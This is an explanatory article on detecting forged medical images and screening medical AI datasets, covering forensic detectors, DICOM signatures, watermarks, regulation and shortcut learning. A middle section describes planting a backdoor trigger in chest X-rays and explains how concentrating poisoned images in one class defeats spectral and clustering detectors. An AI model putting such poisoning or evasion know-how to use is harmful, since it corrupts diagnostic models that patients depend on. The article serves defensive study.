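Comparing a claimant's X-ray with the clinic's own copy works only if that copy is genuine. When there is no trusted copy, a detector can use the pixels to classify the image as authentic, altered or synthetic. A record of origin, such as a digital signature, lets the recipient check who produced the file and whether anyone has changed it since.

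### What a detector looks for

Every scanner leaves its own grain in an image, and a program that paints in a tumour has to invent grain to match. To expose a mismatch, a detector can subtract each pixel from its neighbours. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CTForensics*, built this subtraction into the first layers of a network for CT images. Neighbouring pixels of the same tissue have nearly the same brightness, so the anatomy mostly cancels and the noise remains. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and neighbouring pixels have a correlation of ρ, the difference between neighbours has a standard deviation of

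σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

Suppose the overall noise level σ is 20 units everywhere, but ρ is 0.2 in the real scan and 0.8 in a smoother, painted-in patch. The differences then vary by about 25 units in the scan and 13 in the patch. Noise-reduction software can also smooth a genuine scan, so this clue is not conclusive.

Many generators compute a small image and enlarge it in steps, which can leave a faint repeating pattern. A Fourier transform shows such patterns as spots or streaks. Li, Tan and colleagues compared real and generated CT slices this way. In the real slices, strength declined smoothly from low to high frequencies, while the generated slices had streaks and uneven high frequencies. These traces differed between generators, so a detector that has learned one generator's traces may miss another's.

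Other clues need medical knowledge, and Chen, He and colleagues (2026) listed some in *MedForge* with the help of doctors. An added lesion may end abruptly where a real one would blend into the tissue, and an erased lesion may leave a smudge or a repeated texture. The anatomy may also be implausible. A large mass on one side of the brain should push the midline towards the other side, and the vessels of the retina should narrow steadily as they leave the optic disc. These rules are less useful for small lesions, because even a real small tumour displaces little tissue.

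### Four benchmarks

*Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedForensics, a set of 116,000 ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slide, MRI, CT and X-ray images. Half are synthetic, made by twelve generators. The paper's detector adds layers for fine texture and for noise to the image-and-text network CLIP. Trained on 80% of the images, it averaged 91.6% accuracy on the rest, ranging from 83.4% for X-rays to 98.9% for ultrasound. Accuracy fell to 80.3% with only the texture layers and 82.6% with only the noise layers. Seven older detectors trained on the same images averaged between 60% and 72%.

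All these fakes came from generators the detector had seen in training. Its accuracy fell by five percentage points, to 86.6%, on a test of 1,000 real retinal photographs and 1,000 synthetic ones from a generator outside the collection. MedForensics contains no retinal photographs, so the drop could come from the new generator or the new type of image.

*CTForensics* is a stricter test of how detectors handle unseen generators. Its dataset has 75,990 CT slices. The fakes in the training set all come from one generator, HA-GAN, and those in the test set come from HA-GAN and nine others. The paper's own detector classified every HA-GAN test slice correctly and averaged 95.6% accuracy on the other nine generators. ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from almost 100% on HA-GAN to an average of 58% on the other nine, and did no better than guessing on five of them.

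The detector's weakest result was 80.8%, on a generator called MedSyn. Its average precision there, which depends only on the order of the scores, was 99.9%. The detector had ranked nearly all the fakes above the real slices, but its threshold for calling an image fake was wrong. Engineers could correct the threshold with labelled MedSyn images, but a hospital facing an unknown generator would have no labelled examples from it.

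Li, Tan and colleagues also tested the effects of blur, cropping, JPEG compression and added noise. Accuracy fell by only about one percentage point on average, but each disturbance had a 50% chance of affecting an image, so the loss on disturbed images was about twice as large, and about five points for noise. The training images also included blurred and compressed ones.

A more serious concern is that all the real slices, in training and testing, came from one public collection, CT-RATE. Two of the ten generators added or removed tumours in scans from an earlier test set, so most of each slice shows genuine tissue, probably from another collection. A detector that had only learned to recognise CT-RATE would label these slices fake without detecting the edit. Unaltered scans from other hospitals would reveal this shortcut, but the benchmark has none. The team leaves clinical use to future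 work.

*MedForge* covers edits to chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. It has 30,000 real images, 30,000 with an added lesion and 30,000 with a lesion removed. The images span 19 conditions, and the edits were made with ten image editors. Its detector, a vision-language model, first marks the suspicious area, then gives written reasons and a verdict. It was right in 99.2% of cases.

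When Chen, He and colleagues left four editors out of the training data, average accuracy fell to 93.9%. The fall looks small because the test also included the six editors used in training. The accuracy figures for each kind of image imply that the detector missed about 2,070 of the 20,000 edited images. If nearly all of these came from the four unseen editors, which made about 8,000 of the images, the detector missed about a quarter of their edits.

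The written reasons are weaker evidence than the verdicts. A language model wrote the example explanations used in training after being told where the edit was, so the detector learned to produce plausible explanations for a known answer. A version that gave only a verdict was slightly more accurate, at 99.4%. The median overlap between the area the detector marked and the true edit was only 25% (the shared area divided by the combined area).

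The *MedForge* paper reports no test on compressed images or in a hospital. In *MedForge-RSI*, two of its authors, Chen and Feng (2026), tested the same detector on images distorted by heavy resizing, printing and rescanning, or screen capture. They also tried to improve it without retraining the network. The model wrote notes and small measuring programs in response to its own errors, and the system kept only the notes and programs that passed a test on other labelled images. The table compares the original detector with one of the best adapted versions on 2,000 clean and 2,000 distorted images.

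| Detector and images | Accuracy | Real images wrongly flagged | Edited images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, clean | 76.5% | 46% | 99% |
| Original, distorted | 59.0% | 78% | 96% |
| Adapted, clean | 87.9% | 11% | 86% |
| Adapted, distorted | 70.5% | 41% | 82% |

The first row is puzzling because the clean images came from the same held-out part of *MedForge* on which the detector had previously reached 99.2%. Chen and Feng attribute the losses to deployment conditions, but that does not explain the errors on these clean images. The cause may be a difference in how the model was run in the two experiments. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a hospital should not rely on either figure.

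An edit to a CT scan may affect only a few of its cross-sections. *HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that scores small patches, combines them into a score for each cross-section and then combines 32 cross-sections at a time. It learns how much weight to give each patch and cross-section, and these weights also show which areas most influenced the result. The team used lung scans in which four generators had added or removed nodules, training the detector on one generator's edits at a time and testing it on those of the other three. Across the twelve pairs of training and test generators, the AUROC averaged 0.92 and ranged from 0.84 to 0.99, while the best competing detector averaged 0.83. The location with the highest weight lay inside the edit in about 71% of cases.

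The detector scores each 32-slice block of a long scan and gives the whole scan the highest of those scores, which can raise the number of false alarms. If each block of a genuine scan had a 2% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a scan with ten blocks would have about an 18% chance of at least one. All the scans come from one chest collection, and Pontorno and colleagues say that future work must test on data from several centres and different scanner settings.

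| Benchmark | Known generators | Unseen generators | Compression or resizing | Use in a clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedForensics | 91.6% accuracy | 86.6% | Not reported | Not tested |
| *CTForensics* | 100% | 95.6% | Compression, and cropping with enlargement | Not tested |
| *MedForge* | 99.2% | 93.9%, with six of ten editors known | Not in the original paper; 59.0% in *MedForge-RSI* | Not tested |
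| *HexMIL* | Not reported | AUROC 0.92 | Not reported | Not tested |

These percentages cannot be used to rank the detectors, because each benchmark has different images and fakes. Research on ordinary photographs and videos also suggests caution. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites evidence that compression and resolution revealed which images were fake in GenImage, a widely used benchmark. It also cites a test on fakes shared on social media in 2024, in which no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) proposes a useful check: measure how well a general image network does on a benchmark without any forensic training. A high score would suggest that the real and fake images differ in some easily detected way that has nothing to do with the forgery.

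### When fakes are rare

Benchmarks contain a far larger share of fakes than a hospital archive presumably does. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are fake, and a detector has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fake images | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 real images | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Of the 5,090 flagged images, 95 are fake, or about one in 54. If the hospital blocked flagged images automatically, it would also delay 4,995 genuine ones, including some from patients who need urgent treatment. Five fakes would still get through, and staff might trust them more because they had passed the check.

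Human reviewers can prevent most of this harm, but only if they have better evidence than the image itself. At two minutes per image, reviewing the flagged images would take 170 hours. If the reviewers judged by eye and were right three-quarters of the time, about as often as the radiologists in the earlier experiments, they would reject about 1,250 genuine images and pass 24 of the 95 fakes. Reviewers would do better to compare the file with the scanner's original, look at earlier scans or, where safe, repeat the examination. During the review, doctors should still be able to see the image, with a warning.

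For half of the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the detector could flag no more than 95 of the 99,900 real images, which requires a specificity of 99.9%. On its own benchmark, the *MedForge* detector wrongly flagged 89 of about 10,000 real images. At that rate, it would flag almost 900 real images in this archive, and only about one alarm in ten would be correct. To be 95% confident that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need to test it on about 3,000 real images, even if it flagged none of them.

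The same detector is more useful where forgery is more common. An alarm from a detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity multiplies the odds that an image is fake by 95/5, or 19. In the archive, that raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:53. Among an insurer's suspicious claims, if 5% of the images are forged, it raises them from 1:19 to 1:1, so half the flagged images would still be genuine. An alarm would then justify asking the clinic for its copy of the image, but not accusing anyone of fraud.

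### What a DICOM signature verifies

Checking a record of origin does not require recognising every new generator. To sign an image, software first uses a hash function to reduce the data to a short number, such as one of 256 bits, which changes if even a single pixel changes. The software then uses a secret key to turn the number into a signature. Anyone with the corresponding public key can check that the signature still matches the data, and a certificate identifies the key's owner.

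According to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, DICOM has included digital signatures since 2001. The file contains both the signature and the signer's certificate. A creator signature, which the scanner can make, shows that the pixels have not changed since the file was created. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), the current security part of the standard, explains that an authorization signature shows that the pixels are the ones a technician or doctor saw when approving the image.

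A signature protects only the parts of the file it covers. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, lists the minimum contents of a creator signature, which include the pixels, the equipment details and the study's identification numbers, but not the patient's name. Someone could therefore put a different name on a patient's X-ray without invalidating a signature that covers only the minimum. An authorization signature must also cover the details that the technician or doctor can verify, which would include the name if it was on the screen.

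Ordinary processing can break a valid signature. Lossy compression changes the pixels, and removing a patient's name for research changes any signed field that contains it. Even harmless format changes, such as storing compressed pixel data in different-sized pieces or trimming the spaces that pad a text field, can stop the hash from matching. Converting a scan to an ordinary picture file, as Li, Tan and colleagues did for their benchmark, discards the DICOM header and the signature with it.

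The standard deals with this in two ways. One set of rules requires an archive to return every value bit for bit as it received it. NEMA also describes a more flexible set, under which the archive checks the signatures wherever possible when a file arrives. Before forwarding the file, the archive removes any signatures that permitted changes may have broken and adds its own. The final recipient then has to rely on the archive's check, because it can no longer verify the scanner's signature itself.

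According to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, a signature typically stays secure for only a few years, because computers get faster and researchers find weaknesses in the methods, but a hospital may need an image for decades. The current standard still allows the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1. For each function, researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash, so a forger who prepared such a pair could have one file signed and substitute the other. The draft's updated rules would no longer allow either function in new signatures.

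### Images that were false when signed

A signature cannot show that an image was correct when it was signed. If dust lay on the plate reader or the technician selected the wrong patient, the scanner would still sign the image. It also matters where an image is first signed. If the scanner had signed the scans that Mirsky and colleagues altered on a hospital's network, a check at the archive would have exposed the change, but if the archive had added the first signature on arrival, it would have signed the altered scans.

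A forger can delete a file's signature, and its absence proves little as long as most genuine files are also unsigned. A missing signature becomes informative when a hospital knows that a particular scanner signs every image. The hospital can then reject unsigned files attributed to that scanner.

There is little evidence that hospitals do this. Signing is optional under the standard and remains so in the draft. An expert interviewed in Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* said that most of the standard's security features were unusable because manufacturers had not implemented them. He called for creator signatures and for warnings when one is missing or cannot be verified. An older paper, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results*, blamed the lack of a widely used system for issuing and checking keys. Some products evidently do sign, since Zhang, Ge and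 colleagues discuss how to handle decades of old signatures, but they give no numbers. A hospital could count the signed files in its archive and test how many of the signatures are still valid.

### Content credentials and watermarks

Photographs from a patient's phone usually don't start out as DICOM files. For ordinary media, a coalition of companies publishes the C2PA standard, which lets a camera or editing program attach a signed statement about a file's origin and edits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that some cameras, Adobe's software and several image generators already support it. But support is voluntary, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the statement. A clinic that receives skin photographs through an app would have to make sure the app preserves the statement.

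A valid C2PA signature shows that the statement has not changed since someone signed it. Its truth still depends on the signer (*Media Integrity and Authentication*, 2026). The standard lets a signer exclude parts of the file from the check, so changes there can go unnoticed (*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026). An attacker can also remove the statement and attach a newly signed false one (*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, 2026).

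*Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes signing images in a protected part of the camera's processor and recording how the camera handled them. This would make it harder to alter a picture before the camera signs it. But a patient could still photograph a screen showing somebody else's rash, and the camera would correctly certify that it had taken the picture.

A watermark is a pattern in the pixels, usually too faint to see, so it can survive when the header is lost. A generator can add one to mark its output, and a dataset's owner can add one to trace copies. Software detects the watermark by multiplying each pixel by the expected pattern and adding up the results, which brings out the pattern much as averaging brings out a pulse in video.

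Some watermarks survive moderate compression, but cropping, resizing or deliberate removal can defeat them. Others break at the slightest change, which reveals editing but also means that routine compression sets off a false alarm. A missing watermark doesn't show that an image is real, because a forger can choose a generator that adds none.

A watermark in medical training data can become a shortcut. For example, if only the images of a rare disease are synthetic, a model can learn to diagnose the disease from their watermark. Engineers should record separately which images are synthetic, and check that adding the watermark to a healthy patient's image does not change the model's answer.

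### Legal duties in late 2026

The EU AI Act addresses both provenance and poisoning, but its main requirements for medical devices do not yet apply in December 2026. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage the quality of their training data and know its origin. Article 15 requires them to protect their systems against attacks, including, where appropriate, data poisoning and deliberately misleading inputs. For AI in medical devices that need outside certification, which includes most diagnostic imaging software, the Act as adopted in 2024 sets a starting date of August 2, 2027, which the European Commission proposed to postpone in November 2025. Manufacturers must already follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires them to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security.

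Article 50 of the AI Act requires makers of image generators to mark synthetic output in a form that software can detect. The original starting date was August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed extra time for generators already on the market, so their deadline depends on the amended text. These marks would help a hospital recognise output from companies that comply, but a forger could use a generator that doesn't add them.

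In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set binding security requirements since March 2023 for companies seeking approval for a device that contains software and can connect to the internet. These companies must submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and list its software components. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its cybersecurity guidance how companies can meet these requirements, including how to protect the integrity of data.

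The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning as a threat and recommends that companies describe how they address it. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, makes recommendations, so a company may use another method that satisfies the law. Zhang, Ge and colleagues cite the cybersecurity guidance as one reason to modernise DICOM signatures, but neither that guidance nor the AI Act specifically requires hospitals to sign their scans or run a detector on them.

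## Tests of methods that screen datasets and trained models

Detectors and signatures apply to one image at a time, so they cannot reveal a fault in the makeup of a dataset, such as one hospital supplying most of the sick patients. Developers therefore also need to screen the whole dataset, then the trained model, and then repair any faults they find.

### Headers, burned-in text and image quality

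The first checks need only the files. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) tests the free program AutoQC on X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries. AutoQC evens out brightness, paints over burned-in text, crops empty borders, corrects rotated images and flags poor ones for human review.

The file headers did not reliably identify the direction of view. Only 56.5% gave it in the series description, and 2.9% of those would have labelled a side view as frontal.

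AutoQC removed all text from about 97% of the test images that had any (88.5% of all test images; another 8.9% had no text). In about one image in 200, it painted over part of the lungs because of jewellery or metal on clothing. To see whether text matters, the team trained networks to recognise the direction of view. The network trained on the original X-rays became less accurate when the text was removed, so it had partly relied on the text. Networks trained without text did well whether the team painted over the text or blacked it out.

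AutoQC's quality score caught only 34% of the poor images and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the good ones. It missed scratches and dead pixels, which were especially common in one of the test collections, so developers who use AutoQC still need someone to check for these faults. The score caught all the poor images that didn't have them.

### Duplicates, foreign images and wrong labels

The next checks compare images with each other. SelfClean, the method in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2023), trains a network, without using the diagnoses, to give similar images similar lists of numbers, called features. Two images with nearly the same features are probably duplicates. An image whose features are very different from those of all the others may not belong in the collection, and an image may have the wrong label if the images with the most similar features have a different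 diagnosis.

SelfClean's automatic mode estimated that VinDr-BodyPartXR, a set of 16,086 X-rays of different body parts, contains 263 images that do not belong in it. It also estimated that the skin collection ISIC-2019 contains 1,200 near-duplicates among 33,569 images. These counts do not show what the program missed.

Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025), in *CleanPatrick*, supply a better test. They collected almost 500,000 judgements from 933 people with medical knowledge on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of about 16,600 skin photographs from two online atlases. SelfClean's automatic mode had estimated far fewer faults in the same collection:

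| Fault | Human judgements | SelfClean, automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign images | 4% | 0.1% |
| Near-duplicates | 21% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels | 32% | 0.6% |

The program did reasonably well on duplicates, though Gröger and colleagues found that software struggles when one photograph is a crop of another. Wrong labels are much harder to detect. Three methods ranked the photographs by how likely they were to be mislabelled. SelfClean reached an AUROC of 0.58, while Confident Learning and NoiseRank both reached 0.48, no better than guessing. The human figure of 32% is also uncertain, because many skin diseases look alike and the reviewers agreed less about labels than about the other faults.

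A developer should therefore not delete images just because a program flagged them. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a more careful way to clean test sets. The researchers discarded a foreign image, or one image from a duplicate pair, only if all the experts agreed. They reported the estimated frequency of label errors but left the errors in place, because experts had reviewed only the labels that SelfClean ranked as most suspicious. Removing those errors would have made networks similar to SelfClean look better than they are.

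Synthetic images that a developer deliberately adds to a dataset need to be compared, as a group, with real ones. *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) describes a statistical tool for doing this. Researchers at Virginia Tech and three other universities tested the tool on mammograms, but the article gives no accuracy figures.

### Planted examples

Methods for finding poisoned images usually examine the features inside a network trained on the suspect data. Tamang (2026) tested two of these methods in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, applying each to one diagnosis at a time. The spectral method finds the direction in which the features of the images with that diagnosis vary most, and scores each image by its squared distance from their average along that direction. The clustering method splits the images into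 two groups and flags the smaller one if it contains at most 35% of them.

Tamang used 4,708 chest X-rays, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, and put a white square in the corner of some pneumonia images, which he relabelled as healthy. About 47 altered images were enough for the backdoor to work on 98.9% of the test images with the square. Few studies have measured how many altered X-rays a backdoor needs, but the images here were tiny and the square covered more than 1% of each. He ran the same test on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 ordinary photographs in ten equal classes.

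| Share of the dataset planted | X-rays: spectral AUROC | X-rays: planted images flagged by clustering | Photographs: spectral AUROC | Photographs: planted images flagged by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 99.6% | 0.93 | 91.6% |
| 5% | 0.94 | 99.8% | 0.81 | 96.0% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 99.5% | 0.55 | 0% |

Both methods failed in the last row on photographs, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. The 5,000 planted photographs had joined a class of 5,000 genuine ones, so they made up half of it, and the clustering method never flags a group that large. The spectral method fails for a related reason. If planted images make up a fraction f of a class, and their average lies a distance D from that of the genuine images, the class average is

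f × D from the genuine images and (1 − f) × D from the planted ones

With 500 planted photographs, f is 1/11 and the planted images are ten times as far from the average as the genuine ones. With 5,000, the two groups are equally far from the average, so the score cannot separate them. Tamang also averaged the two methods' scores. The combined score had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on the X-rays but could not help where both methods had failed.

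The share of planted images within one diagnosis therefore matters more than their share of the dataset. In a collection of a million images, 200 planted ones could escape both methods if the attacker labels them as a disease with only 200 genuine images. Tamang did not test shares below 1%, so the results do not show whether the methods would find 300 planted images among 900,000 healthy ones. Clustering raised no false alarms on the clean X-rays, but in two of five runs it flagged about 1,500 or more of the 50,000 clean photographs. A hospital that buys a finished product usually could not run these tests, because they require the training data and the network's internal features.

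### Links between the diagnosis and recorded details

None of these checks tests whether an unaltered image reveals its source. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does, called G-AUDIT. For every recorded detail, such as age or scanner, G-AUDIT calculates utility, which measures how much the detail reveals about the diagnosis, and detectability, which measures how well a network can recover the detail from the image. A detail can become a shortcut only if both are above zero.

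In 25,331 skin images from ISIC 2019, the year the image was taken and its original height and width ranked highest. Age had some utility but was hard to detect, and skin colour had no utility even though it was fairly detectable. Drenkow and colleagues had resized all the images to the same dimensions before the test, so traces of the original size must have survived. They suggest that size and year are proxies for the camera or clinic, and estimate that a model relying fully on such a detail could lose about 0.2 in AUROC if its link to the diagnosis disappeared.

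An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified nearly imperceptible marks that researchers had inserted into images. The researchers confirmed this with hundreds of trained models. The method can rank only details that somebody recorded, so Drenkow and colleagues' claim that it would have found watermarks and chest drains automatically is true only if the dataset has a column for them.

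### Changing one thing in the image

The most direct way to check a trained model is to change one thing in an image and see whether unrelated predictions change. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built an editor that adds a finding, such as a lung mass, to a real chest X-ray. They added six findings, one at a time, to X-rays that had none, and ran four public models on the edited images.

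All four models raised their scores for findings that the team had not asked the editor to add. ElixrB reacted most strongly, with its scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lung tissue (oedema) rising by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ reacted least, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points.

Some of these increases are probably correct, since a model is right to report an enlarged heart if the edited image shows one. Two radiologists, who read 400 edited images each, found an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of images where the team had asked for something else, and in 92% of those with added oedema. The models may also react to traces left by the generator, which would explain why both ElixrB and Ark+ tended to report oedema whatever the editor had added. Running X-rays through the editor without asking for a finding would be a useful control.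 The radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic, but they saw no real ones for comparison.

Cooke and colleagues then trained their own model on 65,315 real X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. In external tests, its AUROC for five of the six findings was 1% to 11% higher than that of a public model trained on the same real collection. The two models had different training and test splits, so the synthetic images may not explain the whole gain. The new model also made the opposite mistake, tending to underestimate a second disease when one was already present, because each edit had added only one disease.

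### Heat maps and OSCAR

Many developers instead look at a heat map, which colours each part of an image by how much it affects the model's output. Heat maps are weak evidence of what a model relies on. Cooke and colleagues cite studies in which the maps stayed nearly the same after researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, so a map may show the edges in the picture more than how the model produced its output. If a drain lies across the collapsed lung, a bright patch there could mean that the model used the drain as a shortcut or that it detected the collapse itself. Scanner noise covers the whole image, so a model that relies on it may produce no bright patch.

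OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, turns heat maps into a statistical test. It compares three networks: the one under audit, one that predicts the suspected detail (such as the patient's sex) and one trained on balanced data to diagnose the disease. OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their importance to each network. It then measures how far the audited network agrees with the sex network beyond what the balanced network explains:

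(r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between the rankings of the audited and sex networks, and r₂ and r₃ are the correlations of each of those rankings with the balanced network's. If r₁ is 0.8 and r₂ and r₃ are both 0.5, the result is 0.73, which suggests a shortcut. If r₂ and r₃ are both 0.9 instead, the result is about −0.05, so the correlations with the balanced network explain all the agreement between the audited and sex networks.

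One test used networks trained on chest X-rays in which sex almost perfectly predicted fluid around the lung. The result was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network design and the regions, and it fell to around zero as the link between sex and fluid weakened. Testing only whether a network contains information about sex would not have identified the biased network, because that information was about as easy to recover from the balanced one.

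OSCAR can detect signals that people cannot see, but the user must name the suspected detail and the images must line up. Its map also did little to help repair models that read X-rays. The researchers reduced the influence of the suspicious regions and measured accuracy in the group where the model did worst. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, this accuracy rose from 21% to 75% with one network design. On X-rays, where the groups were the four combinations of sex and disease, it rose from 26% to 30% with that design and fell from 35% to 33% with another. The X-ray map was diffuse, so there was no small region to suppress.

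### Repairs

Retraining is a stronger remedy. Müller and Berens compared several methods on the X-rays and retinal scans described in the first section. The simplest method is rebalancing, which means showing the network the rare combinations more often.

Other methods try to separate the disease from the confounding signal inside the network. The network summarises each image in four numbers, two for diagnosing the disease and two for predicting the confounder. Training then minimises

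classification error + λ × dependence between the two pairs

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One measure of dependence is distance correlation, which is zero only if the pairs are statistically independent. Another is mutual information, which a second network estimates. Adversarial training works differently, by penalising the main network whenever a second one can predict the confounder from its features. The table gives the AUROC on test images with the link reversed.

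| Repair | X-rays (sex) | Retinal scans (noise filter) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did almost as well as the best methods. On the retinal scans, separation appeared to add some benefit, though the result for rebalancing varied widely between training runs. All of these methods require knowing which training images carry the confounding signal.

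Kina and Petersen leave the trained network alone and correct its scores separately for patients with and without a chest drain. The principle is easiest to see in odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at a common rate) / (odds of disease in that group's training images)

They fitted a correction curve to each group's validation images. This brought their standard network's two AUROCs, given earlier as 0.23 and 0.995, to 0.73. The higher one fell because the drain no longer helped. With the foundation model MedSigLIP, the AUROC for distinguishing sick patients without a drain from healthy patients with one rose from 0.57 to 0.87, while the AUROC for the opposite pairing fell from 0.89 to 0.76. The first AUROC was now higher than the second, which suggests that the correction went too far. The correction also works only if the hospital knows whether each new patient's image shows a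 drain.

### One dataset through the whole sequence

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 of them from sick patients. Hospital A supplied 800 of the sick patients' X-rays and 900 of the healthy patients', and it stamps a letter in the corner of its images. These are the same proportions as in the marker calculation in the first section, so an otherwise neutral X-ray scores 47% with the stamp and 2.4% without it. In a second version of the dataset, Hospital A's images have no stamp, but its scanner leaves an invisible noise pattern. The table shows the expected result of each step.

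| Step | Stamp | Scanner trace |
|---|---|---|
| Text removal | Finds and usually removes it | Misses it |
| Search for duplicates and foreign images | Misses it | Misses it |
| Search for wrong labels | Flags correct images | Flags correct images |
| Clustering for planted images | May flag correct images | May flag correct images |
| Audit of recorded details | Finds it if the hospital is on record | Finds it if the hospital is on record |
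| Adding or removing the signal | Confirms that the model uses it | Not possible until someone isolates the trace |
| OSCAR, with the hospital as the detail | Should mark the corner | Should give a diffuse map |

Searching for wrong labels could strengthen the shortcut. A classifier that relies on the stamp gives low scores to sick patients without it and high scores to healthy patients with it, so the correct labels of both groups look wrong. If the developer deleted half of each group, the share of sick patients would rise from 47% to 64% among stamped images and fall from 2.4% to 1.2% among the others. Clustering carries a similar risk, because the smaller cluster of sick patients may be the 200 without a stamp.

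The developer first finds the stamp during text removal and the scanner trace during the audit of recorded details. Knowing the hospital removes about 35% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis (0.16 of 0.47 bits), so the hospital's utility is high. The developer measures detectability by training a network to identify the hospital from the image. This is worth doing even after text removal, because the painted-over corner may still identify Hospital A.

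Rebalancing this dataset would be difficult. For the disease to be as common among unstamped images as among stamped ones, each of the 200 unstamped sick patients would have to appear 36 times, and the network might memorise them. Collecting X-rays from more sick patients at other hospitals would be better. Until then, the developer could correct the scores by group, using the overall rate of 10%. This correction divides the odds by 8 for stamped images and multiplies them by 4.5 for the rest. The score for the neutral stamped X-ray falls from 47% to 10%, and the score for the suspicious unstamped one rises from 11% to 36%, which are the correct scores. The developer would have no correction factor for a third hospital with a different stamp or scanner.

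### Signals that nobody suspected

The main objection to this sequence is that many of its steps require someone to suspect the signal first, and no list of suspected signals will ever be complete. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, for example, cites evidence that models can use the cables of a heart monitor to detect collapsed areas of lung, and notes that different shortcuts interact in complex ways.

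Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried using a language model to list misleading signals. They trained a classifier on 1,152 chest X-rays in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did. A second program broke down the internal signals of the underlying image network into 12,288 features, each tending to respond to one kind of thing. The team kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups, and the language model Claude Opus 5.5 rated how spurious each was from 0 to 10. It rated 38 features 8 or higher, including those for drains, monitor leads, burned-in text with side markers, and the edges of the image.

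The team then retrained the classifier with a penalty for responding to these features. Before the retraining, its accuracy on the worst-performing group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. With the penalty, several versions matched or exceeded 56.0%. These accuracies are still poor for a diagnosis, and each test group had only 25 patients, so 56% is about 14 of them.

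The language model did not see any drain labels, but other parts of the experiment required them. The team used 600 X-rays balanced by drain status to work out how the network represents the suspicious features, and chose its settings by worst-group accuracy, which also requires drain labels. Developers who had never thought of drains could not have prepared those X-rays. The method would probably find a printed stamp, since it flagged burned-in text. It seems less likely to find scanner noise, which gives the language model nothing to recognise, but the team did not test this.

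When signals are invisible, good records are a more dependable starting point than a list of suspected signals. If the dataset names the hospital, department and scanner for each image, a developer can test whether these details predict the diagnosis and whether a network can recognise them from the image, without knowing what trace they leave. These tests miss differences that nobody recorded, such as a software change on the same scanner. Testing the model at a hospital that supplied no training data may expose some of those differences, unless they are linked to the diagnosis in the same way there.

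A hospital that buys a finished model can run a simpler version of this check. It can collect X-rays of patients whom other examinations have shown to be healthy, and compare the model's average scores between scanners. If one scanner's patients score much higher, either the model is responding to the scanner or those patients differ in some other way, such as age. X-raying the same phantom, a plastic replica of a chest, on each scanner would help to distinguish these explanations, because any difference in scores could not come from the patients.
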